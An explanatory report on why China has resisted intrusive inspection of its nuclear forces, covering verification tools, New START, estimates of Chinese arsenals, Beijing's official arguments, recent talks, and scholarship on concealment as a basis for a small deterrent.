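# China and the verification of nuclear arms control: why it has resisted intrusive inspection, and what that means for agreements on AI

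## How arms control is verified, and what China's nuclear forces look like

Arms control verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping its arms control commitments. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War and began sending inspectors to each other's missile bases in the late 1980s. China, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, admits international inspectors to its chemical industry and some civilian nuclear plants, but it has never opened its nuclear forces to foreign inspection or agreed to limits on their size.

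China's reasons for resisting intrusive inspection matter for any nuclear treaty that would include it, and they have begun to matter for artificial intelligence as well. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept. Its researchers doubt that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three large nuclear powers. Under any replacement, each country will still need a way to check whether the others are complying.

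### The tools of verification

Governments have a handful of tools for verifying arms control, which differ mainly in how intrusive they are for the inspected state. The least intrusive are national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismic sensors and other remote instruments for checking on another state. A government can use these without anyone's consent, and treaties add a duty not to interfere with them. The United States and Russia promised not to hide treaty-limited weapons from each other's satellites, with exceptions for covers at intercontinental missile bases and for weather shelters.

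China has no such duty to other states regarding its missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, describe satellite images from April and May 2024 that show camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at one Chinese missile field. The researchers, who work at the Federation of American Scientists, think crews were repairing faulty silo lids, but this is an inference because China did not have to explain the covers.

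In a data exchange, each party hands over a list of its treaty-limited weapons with their types, numbers and locations. Each party keeps its list current by sending notifications when it builds, moves or scraps a weapon. The other parties can check the list using satellites and inspectors. Without a right to check it, the list would be only a transparency measure, meaning information that a state gives voluntarily.

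In remote monitoring, the parties agree to place instruments at fixed points and share the readings. The best-known example is the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations built to verify the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where treaty-limited items or activities are, or might be. Some inspections, such as counting crates in a depot, reveal little about the host country. An inspection becomes intrusive when it gives access to sensitive places, objects or data, such as missile bases, warheads or command posts. To make inspections less intrusive, negotiators use managed access, a set of rules that lets the host shroud or withhold sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question.

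### New START, 2011–2026

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, combined most of these tools. The United States and Russia signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could have at most 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty also limited each side to 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

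To count the warheads on missiles, the parties counted re-entry vehicles, the casings that each hold one warhead and protect it on its way back through the atmosphere. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally keeps bombs on its aircraft and an inspector would have found none to count. The parties did not count warheads in storage.

Each missile, launcher and bomber carried a unique identifier, roughly a serial number, that inspectors could check against the exchanged lists. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. This was less intrusive than START I, New START's 1991 predecessor, under which American monitors watched the plant continuously. The Bush administration agreed to end that arrangement and Russia refused to restore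 it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

Each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these, called Type One, took place at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, Type Two, covered sites with only non-deployed systems. A Type One inspection at a missile base ran roughly as follows:

1. The inspecting side announced a visit at short notice and sent its team to the base.
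2. The host declared how many re-entry vehicles sat on each deployed missile there.
3. The inspectors picked one missile.
4. The host exposed the missile's front end. It could drape the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, but each needed its own cover, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation).
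5. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the total with the declaration.

Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the host could not know which one they would choose. Suppose a state had misdeclared one missile in ten, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random each year. They would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one false entry in the first year, and about an 88 per cent chance over two years. These figures only illustrate the principle, because real inspections were not random draws and some of the ten yearly inspections were at bomber bases. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the negotiations, told the Senate that each side would know the other had a good chance of uncovering discrepancies, and that this would deter cheating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to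 New Start*.

For years the system worked much as intended. In the treaty's first year each country used all 18 of its inspections, and the two exchanged about 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. The United States, for example, notified Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours.

Both governments halted inspections in early 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. From 2022 Russia failed to meet its obligation to facilitate American inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for one more year, but Washington did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

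Nothing has replaced it. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why launchers are easier to count than warheads

Satellites can find most missile silos, mobile launchers and their bases. A silo is a large concrete structure that takes months to build and cannot move. Mobile launchers are harder to follow, but they are heavy trucks that need garages and bases. A warhead, however, is small enough to be stored in a tunnel or bunker for decades, and a photograph of the bunker's door doesn't show how many are inside. Even an inspector standing next to a closed container cannot tell whether it holds a warhead or a dummy without measurements that may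 reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

START I therefore used launchers as a stand-in for warheads. The parties assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of launchers. This gave an upper limit, which was sometimes far above the true number. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, attributed more than 5,900 deployed warheads to the United States, when the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200. New START fixed this for warheads on missiles by letting inspectors count them, but it did not cover warheads in storage.

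That gap would matter much more with China, which keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 of China's 620 warheads were deployed in January 2026. On their figures, inspections limited to deployed weapons would cover about 5 per cent of the Chinese stockpile, compared with nearly half of the American one. To count most of China's warheads, inspectors would have to enter storage sites, and under New START neither the United States nor Russia ever let the other's inspectors into such sites to count warheads.

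### China's nuclear forces

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so all the numbers are outside estimates. Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 620 warheads in mid-2026 and believe it to be the fastest-growing in the world. Writing on 1 December 2026, Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, notes that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Growth has slowed of late: Kristensen and Korda add only about 20 warheads for the whole of 2025. Their estimates for January 2026 compare the three largest nuclear powers:

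| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Of these, deployed | perhaps 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | none | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 475 | 400 | 324 |
| Ballistic missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 6 (72) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) |
| Nuclear-capable long-range bombers | 20 | 65 | 60 |

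China thus has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia, yet it has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either. Most of those launchers are new. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three fields in its northern deserts: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart and deep inland, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them. China is also building 30 silos for liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains further south and east.

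It is much less clear how many of the silos hold missiles. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320. No public evidence confirms that any of those missiles carries a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues write that they can match the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. If each silo takes one missile with a single warhead, the satellite images are consistent with anything from zero to 320 warheads, a range about half the size of the estimated arsenal.

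The rest of the land-based force is mostly mobile. China's 132 road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles can leave their bases and disperse. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can travel some 4,000 kilometres and carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and Korda assume that a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role, and this assumption accounts for 100 of the 620 warheads. An inspector testing it would have to examine conventional forces too, because they use the same missile.

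At sea, China has six Type 094 submarines with 12 missiles each. US officials have said privately that the submarines may carry nuclear warheads on patrol, which would break with China's past practice of storing warheads separately, but nobody has confirmed it. The air force has about 20 H-6N bombers with a nuclear mission, a role China revived after years of inactivity.

China keeps most of its warheads in regional depots and a central store in the Qinling mountains. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government said its forces are on a "moderate level of alert" in normal times. The Central Military Commission, the top military command body, would raise that level if China faced a nuclear threat.

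China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that the government repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper.

### Which treaties bind China

China joined most of the main multilateral treaties on weapons of mass destruction between 1984 and 1997, according to the dates in NTI's *Nuclear Disarmament China* and a country profile by the Arms Control Association. The treaties differ widely in how much inspection they provide for.

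| Treaty | Does it bind China? | Does it carry inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, since 1992, as one of five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons; China has opened some civilian plants voluntarily |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, since 1984 | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, ratified 1997 | Yes, including at industrial plants |
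| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified; the treaty is not in force | Yes, but only after entry into force; the monitoring stations already operate |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | No, not signed | Yes, through nuclear safeguards on its members |
| New START | No; only the United States and Russia belonged to it, and it expired in February 2026 | Yes, 18 inspections a year for each side |

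No treaty in force for China requires it to show foreign inspectors its missiles, warheads or command posts, partly because China has declined to negotiate one that would. Yet it has hosted more than 600 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to NTI's *China*, so it does not object to all foreign inspections. The question is why it allows inspectors into its chemical plants but not its missile bases.

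## China's official case: declared intentions first, and the largest arsenals first

The core of the Chinese government's position is decades old. China holds that each country should decide for itself what to reveal about its nuclear forces, that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and that the countries with the most warheads should make deep cuts before anyone asks China to negotiate limits of its own. The fullest recent statements of this position are the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), published in April for that treaty's review conference.

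### Why intentions come before numbers

In the white paper, the government says that nuclear transparency should build trust, take each country's security into account and remain voluntary. It adds that, in the present state of the world, "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". China has already declared that it follows a strategy of self-defence and will never use nuclear weapons first, which the government calls the most practical transparency measure.

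The foreign ministry's April report adds that nuclear powers differ in the size of their forces, their strategies and the threats they face, so the ministry expects them to disclose different things. It also says that some disclosures could help other countries build nuclear weapons, and that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". Strategic stability is a loose term for a situation in which no nuclear power gains by striking first. The ministry probably worries that information a country with a large arsenal can safely reveal could help an attacker find the weapons of a country with a small one.

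Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Nancy Gallagher, who studies arms control at the University of Maryland, have explained this way of thinking to Western readers. On this view, information about numbers reassures a rival only if the two sides already understand their relationship. If Beijing announced tomorrow that it had exactly 620 warheads, American officials who disagreed about China's aims would still disagree. Those who believed that China wanted only enough weapons to retaliate would see restraint, since the figure is a sixth of the American stockpile, while those who believed that it was racing for parity would see proof of that, since the figure is more than double that of 2019.

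American and Soviet negotiators did not believe each other's statements of intent, so they limited things that inspectors could count. A government can change its intentions much faster than it can build a missile field. In that tradition, verification lets governments that distrust each other sign agreements. Chinese officials instead expect trust to come first and detailed openness to follow from it.

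China's preferred sequence offers no way to begin when trust is missing. It also has a disadvantage for China. When researchers found the new silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021, Beijing did not say how many missiles it meant to put in them, so foreign planners had to allow for the possibility that it would fill them all.

China discloses some information of its own choosing. By the ministry's count, it has issued four white papers on arms control and non-proliferation since 1995, and ten on national defence. The ministry also lists a military parade in September 2025 among its transparency measures, because China presented its land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together there for the first time. In March 2026, China took senior diplomats from nearly 20 countries around the 816 plant in Chongqing, a nuclear facility that it had abandoned when construction was 85 per cent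 done. It also notified Russia, the United States and others before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Analysts can learn something from these disclosures, especially the parade, but none of them includes a warhead count.

The ministry writes that effective verification could be an important guarantee of disarmament, and it supports a group of technical experts on the subject at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. But it objects to designing verification measures apart from a specific treaty, and to using a single template for all countries.

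This objection is reasonable but incomplete. Without a limit on the size of China's forces, inspectors would have no number to check those forces against. If China published its missile bases and warhead numbers without a treaty, it would give its rivals information and get no restraint in return. It is harder to explain why China will not negotiate a limit.

### The largest arsenals first

China set out its position in detail in June 1982, at a special session of the United Nations General Assembly on disarmament. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and cut their arsenals by half. The other nuclear powers would then halt their own programmes and negotiate reductions too. Because the proposal specified the size of the cuts, anyone could have said when the two superpowers had met that condition.

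The United States and Russia have long since met China's condition on cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 warheads between them in 1982, and American and Russian military stockpiles now hold about 8,100. China has not joined any reductions. By its 1995 white paper, the government had replaced the fixed share with a call for further substantial cuts. By the 2005 white paper, its wording was close to today's, with a special responsibility for the countries with the largest arsenals.

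China's current position is that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions" in a verifiable, irreversible and legally binding way, and that all nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government does not say how large these reductions must be or who decides whether conditions are ripe, and in practice China decides for itself.

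The best defence of the change is that the ratio between arsenals matters more than the percentage that anyone has cut. In 1982 the United States had roughly a hundred times as many warheads as China, and today it has six times as many. That is still a large gap, and it makes every simple treaty design awkward:

- If all three countries cut by the same percentage, the American and Russian lead stays as it is.
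- If all three accept a ceiling near the current American level, China may build another 3,000 warheads, which Washington would not want.
- If all three accept a ceiling near the current Chinese level, the United States and Russia must each give up more than four-fifths of their stockpiles.

China would therefore have to choose between a treaty that makes its inferiority legally binding and a treaty that the other two would never sign. Missile defence makes the first option look worse to Beijing, because a fixed number of Chinese missiles would be a weaker deterrent each year if the United States kept adding interceptors, which no treaty now limits. In both documents the government condemns Golden Dome, the American programme for a global missile shield with interceptors in space.

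The argument from ratios gets weaker as China builds. The ministry wrote in April that China's force was "nowhere near" those of the United States and Russia. If the Pentagon is right that China will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, the American stockpile at its present size would be less than four times as large. "They'll catch us within 10 years," Trump told reporters on 20 November, according to Associated Press' *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). This is hard to believe, because China would need to add about 300 warheads a year to reach today's American stockpile in a decade, and Kristensen and Korda think it added about 20 in 2025. But even at a slower pace, the gap may narrow until the unfairness argument no longer convinces anyone, and China has never said how narrow that would be.

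The government's other standard claim, that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires, has the same weakness. Senior Colonel Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesperson, repeated it in June 2026 when a reporter asked about the Stockholm institute's finding that China was still expanding its arsenal, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). China made the same claim when it had half as many warheads. The claim could fairly have been true both times, since the minimum depends on what an enemy could destroy or intercept, and the ministry writes that China keeps reassessing its security environment. But because the claim includes no figure, it would fit an arsenal of almost any size, and outsiders cannot use it to predict what China will build.

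Chinese officials also do not always apply the demand evenly. Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee on 16 October 2026 that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic reductions, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He evidently meant the United States, because he then criticised the pursuit of "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", which is how American officials describe their own aim. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has the largest arsenal, with about 700 more stockpiled warheads than the United States. The government does refer to the largest arsenals in the plural in the white paper and the April report. In April, however, the ministry asks only the United States by name to do more about New START, urging it to accept Russia's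 offer on the treaty's limits.

### Checking a pledge of no first use

China's official case rests heavily on its no-first-use pledge, so it depends on whether other governments can believe that pledge. The main objection is that nobody can check it, because it concerns what leaders would do in a crisis, which no satellite or inspector can observe, and because the same missile can be used to strike first or to retaliate. The Soviet Union also made a no-first-use pledge, in 1982, but East German military records later showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned to use nuclear weapons early in a European war.

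Chinese officials and scholars reply that foreigners can tell a force built to strike second from one built to strike first. For most of its nuclear history China kept few weapons, stored the warheads away from the missiles, and trained its missile crews to sit out a nuclear attack underground and fire afterwards. A country that planned to strike first would be foolish to organise its forces this way.

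The government adds that it has conducted fewer nuclear tests than any other recognised nuclear power, has never stationed nuclear weapons abroad, and offers no other country a nuclear umbrella, meaning a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons. The United States, by contrast, keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first largely because it has promised to protect allies from attack, including by conventional forces. China has a defence treaty with North Korea but does not promise to use nuclear weapons on any ally's behalf, so it has less need of that option.

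This reply was strong as long as the practices stayed the same, but they have been changing. In both documents the government says it is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos, and American officials suspect that Chinese submarines carry warheads on patrol. For several years the Pentagon has also reported that China is moving towards what the Chinese military calls early-warning counterstrike, in which it would fire when its sensors detected incoming missiles, without waiting for them to land.

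A country can launch on warning and still keep a no-first-use pledge if it counts an attack as begun once the enemy's missiles are in the air. The phrase "striking only after being attacked" in the government's white paper leaves open whether missiles still in flight would count. China also has a defensive reason to want to be able to launch quickly, since missiles still in their silos when an attack arrives may be destroyed.

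But missiles that can launch within minutes must already have warheads on them, and from outside such a force looks much like one that is ready to strike first. The reports of faster alert weaken the evidence that Chinese scholars used to offer for China's pledge, though they don't show that China has abandoned it. When nearly all the warheads were in storage, foreign governments could be fairly sure that China couldn't start a nuclear war quickly. As China loads more silos, they have to rely more on its word.

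China could restore some of this evidence by letting inspectors confirm that warheads were in storage and away from their missiles. That would mean opening the sites it guards most closely, and China has not proposed it. In January 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use, which had no provision for inspection. In a working paper of July 2024 it suggested that the five could issue a political statement instead of concluding a treaty.

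China's existing agreements on nuclear restraint are also declarations of intent. China and Russia agreed in 1994 not to target strategic nuclear weapons at each other, and China and the United States agreed to the same in 1998. A crew can retarget a modern missile in minutes, and the other side would have no way of knowing.

The same is true of China's main proposal on space. In 2008 China and Russia submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament that would ban weapons in space and the use or threat of force against satellites. They submitted a revised text in 2014. Neither version provides for inspections, leaving verification to a possible later protocol. American officials rejected the draft partly because they saw no way to verify it.

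The ministry does support verification for at least one proposed treaty, an "internationally and effectively verifiable" ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. But negotiations on that ban have not begun, so China has not yet had to say which of its plants inspectors could enter.

### Talks from 2019 to the Shenzhen summit

The first Trump administration tried in 2019 and 2020 to bring China into its arms control talks with Russia, and Beijing refused. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of empty chairs with Chinese flags in front of them. The following month Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. By estimates at the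 time, the United States would have had to cut its arsenal by about nine-tenths.

The United States and China held bilateral talks on nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023, but there was no second round. China chose not to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced in July 2024 that it had suspended the talks.

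The Taiwan dispute better fits the other half of the official case, that openness has to follow a good political relationship, because it had nothing to do with the size of anyone's arsenal. In practice, the talks stop when relations get worse, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. China is not alone in this. The Arms Control Association also notes that Washington broke off its strategic dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

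In October 2026 China still showed no sign of changing its position. The day Li spoke at the United Nations, a reporter in Beijing asked about Trump's remark that he was consulting China and Russia on "denuclearisation". Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, according to Meng (2026), *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*. In April the ministry had called the idea unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic, so if anything its wording had hardened.

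Five weeks later Xi received Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The leaders' joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after UN reform, petroleum production and the International Criminal Court. In two sentences, the leaders repeated an older formula, that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised the dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

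Xi's own published remarks attracted more interest among arms control specialists because he did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. He said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The demand is also missing from the Chinese-language account by Yang and Feng (2026), *习近平主持中俄美元首会晤*, so translation does not explain the omission.

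This sentence does not necessarily signal a change in position, because China has used similar wording for years while still demanding prior cuts. Xi said almost the same thing in a speech in Geneva in January 2017, also without mentioning prior cuts. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs quotes the 2017 sentence in the April report, a few pages before refusing three-way disarmament negotiations.

Xi also did not need to state the demand in Shenzhen, because it applies to negotiations on reducing arsenals, and the three leaders had agreed only to a dialogue on risks. China already takes part in such a dialogue, the P5 process, in which the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty discuss nuclear matters. China has never treated those meetings as a reason to drop its conditions. The omission shows at most that Xi preferred not to confront his guests with a precondition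 in public. A real change of policy would more likely appear in a foreign ministry statement or in instructions to Chinese negotiators.

Trump's account of his exchanges with the Chinese suggests that China still wants the largest arsenals cut first. According to the Arms Control Association, he told Fox News before the meeting that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. Trump is the only source for this, and he is not a careful one. In the same interview he put China's arsenal at 400 to 500 weapons, well below the usual estimates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Deal limiting nuclear weapons with Xi, Vladimir Putin will be hard*.

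If he described the offer accurately, though, it would matter more than anything in the declaration. A cut of 2,000 warheads is about 54 per cent of the American stockpile, close to the half that China asked for in 1982 and far less than Fu Cong demanded in 2020. It would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times as many as China has now. Trump said that such a reduction would be very hard for him. China would also be offering a freeze, which would give inspectors something to check, whereas its published position promises only to join negotiations when conditions are ripe.

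Several American observers expected little from the summit or saw little in its results. On the day it took place, Feng argued in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (2026) that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to win concessions from Washington. The breakdown of the 2023 talks because of Taiwan is consistent with that. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the P5 process has produced no tangible results on disarmament since it began in 2010. He blames all three leaders, and Trump in particular for letting New START expire without seeking a successor.

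Hui Zhang of Harvard's Belfer Center was more hopeful about what a short meeting could do. On the eve of the summit, Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, urged the leaders to agree on principles and tell their experts to begin negotiating, since nobody could settle warhead numbers in a day. This order suits the Chinese preference for intentions before numbers. The leaders restated one principle but did not tell their experts to negotiate.

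The dialogue may also run into trouble because the two governments mean different things by reducing nuclear risks. American officials usually mean practical arrangements such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. In the white paper, the Chinese government says that no such measure suits every nuclear power, and it accuses unnamed countries of hypocrisy for creating crises while calling for lower risks. It proposes instead that the other nuclear powers give up first use, which Washington has always declined to do.

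Inspection has barely come up. Fox News asked Trump before the summit whether he would propose inspections in all three countries, and he answered, "I think it's fine." Xi does not mention inspection in his published remarks.

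## The case that secrecy protects a smaller nuclear force

Chinese strategists have a more practical reason for secrecy than those their government gives in public. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its arsenal can deter a nuclear attack only if some of it would survive one. A small force survives mainly because an attacker cannot find all of it. Inspectors would learn where the weapons are, and their governments could then target those weapons.

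### Hiding as a substitute for numbers

Wu Riqiang, now a professor at Tsinghua University, has worked out this argument in detail. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, begins with a demanding standard called assured retaliation. A country meets it if an enemy could attack without any warning, while the country's forces were at their normal level of alert, and some weapons would still survive and hit back. Wu lists four ways to get there:

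- build so many weapons that an attacker cannot destroy them all;
- keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times;
- keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning;
- keep mobile missiles moving at random on land.

Wu concluded in 2013 that China did none of these things. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, kept its missiles off alert, and kept its mobile launchers in garrisons and tunnels in peacetime.

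China relied on what Wu calls first-strike uncertainty, the chance that an attacker who tried to destroy every Chinese nuclear weapon would miss some. He regards concealment as the main source of this uncertainty. Concealment may save missiles that would otherwise be hit. Even imperfect concealment can deter an attack, because enemy leaders can't be confident that they have found every weapon. If American analysts had located every Chinese launcher, they still could not prove to their president that they had missed none.

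Inspection might therefore hurt China more than satellites do. An official list of silo coordinates, confirmed by visiting inspectors, would replace an analyst's best guess with locations an American president could rely on. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange such lists, with site diagrams, under START I. Wu writes that, from the Chinese perspective, disclosing the location of silos would undermine deterrence, but does not claim that American reconnaissance satellites are unable to find them.

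Inspectors could also learn the locations of the tunnels and launch sites that mobile missiles depend on. That information would stay useful for years, whereas a truck's position is out of date within hours. In peacetime, crews keep the missiles underground. If China's leaders expected an attack, the crews would drive the missiles to hidden sites and later to launch sites. If an attack came unexpectedly, they would wait it out in the tunnels, then roll the missiles out and fire. When Wu wrote, crews could fire only from sites they had surveyed in advance. An enemy could therefore prevent a launch by destroying all those sites, even without finding the missiles, and might trap the missiles underground by bombing the tunnel entrances.

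### Assured or merely possible

China relied on concealment long before Wu described it as a strategy. Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), describe a force that stayed small and vulnerable for three decades. By the early 1990s China reportedly had only four DF-5s, its first missiles able to reach Washington. When the missile force began to write down its principles in the 1980s, its ideas about survival mostly involved using decoys and hiding its size and where it was based. A 1987 Chinese military textbook called for more bases and more mobility "so that the enemy cannot determine our launch sites".

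Fravel and Medeiros, two American scholars of China's military, call this approach assured retaliation. They mean that China's leaders thought a small number of survivable weapons would be enough, although the leaders never said how many. Deng Xiaoping told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that anyone who tried to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation".

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", and inferred that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

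If China could count on retaliating, it could reveal a good deal to inspectors with little risk. But if Wu is right, much of its deterrent was the attacker's doubt, which inspectors would have reduced.

The historical record does not fully settle whether China created this doubt on purpose or just accepted it. Fravel and Medeiros point out that the Cultural Revolution stopped most Chinese military research for a decade, and that the missile force had little say in how many weapons it received. Wu notes that China's leaders put political control ahead of the weapons' survival when they stored warheads away from the missiles. If they had feared a surprise attack most, they would probably have kept more missiles ready to fire. Wu argues that they thought the possibility of retaliation was enough to deter an attack.

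Wu doesn't put a number on how much doubt is enough, but he cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. China promises nuclear protection to no allies, so it only has to deter, which is the easier task.

Chinese strategists have some grounds for taking the possibility of a disarming strike seriously. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2006 that the United States could carry one out against China. Wu objected that they had assumed perfect American intelligence, but inspections would make that assumption more realistic.

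Washington has also declined to say whether it accepts that China can retaliate. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine whether the United States should keep its capability for damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm from retaliation. They quote Chinese experts who found it telling that American officials could not answer the question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" The American programmes include missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and radar that tracks moving vehicles. Li and Wu (2024) write that these programmes have lasted for several decades and have improved more in quality than in quantity.

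### What hiding is worth: a worked example

Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each Chinese launcher it has located, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A located launcher survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A launcher the attacker hasn't located always survives. If China has N launchers and hides a share h of them, an average of N × [h + 0.04 × (1 − h)] survive.

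The last column of the table adds a missile defence that can stop ten incoming warheads, assuming that each surviving launcher fires one.

| Launchers | Share hidden | Warheads the attacker uses | Launchers that survive, on average | Warheads that get past the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | none | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | one fifth | 38 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 300 | none | 600 | 12 | about 2 |
| 300 | one fifth | 480 | 70 | about 60 |

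The small force's ability to retaliate depends mostly on hiding launchers. If the attacker has located all 24, about one survives on average, and there is a 38 per cent chance (0.96²⁴) that none does. If China hides about five of them, the attacker can expect at least those five to fire back, and the average number of survivors rises to 5.6. To get the same average without hiding any, China would need about 140 launchers, or about 115 more.

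A larger force gets some protection from its size alone. Destroying most of 300 launchers takes 600 warheads, at two per launcher. That is about a third of the number the United States deploys, and it would want to keep many of the rest to deter Russia. But size gives less protection as weapons become more accurate. If each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of success rather than 80 per cent, only 3 of 300 located launchers would survive instead of 12. If a fifth of the launchers were hidden, the same improvement would reduce the number of survivors only from 70 to 62.

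Better sensors can weaken the protection that concealment provides. If new radar satellites halved the hidden share of the 24-launcher force, the number of surviving launchers would drop from 5.6 to 3.3.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out a good deal. Two warheads aimed at the same wrong coordinates would both miss, so more launchers might survive than calculated. But a surviving launcher is useless if nobody can order it to fire. Fravel and Medeiros note that for decades the Chinese military relied mainly on radio links that a first strike could have disabled.

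### Missile defence and precise conventional weapons

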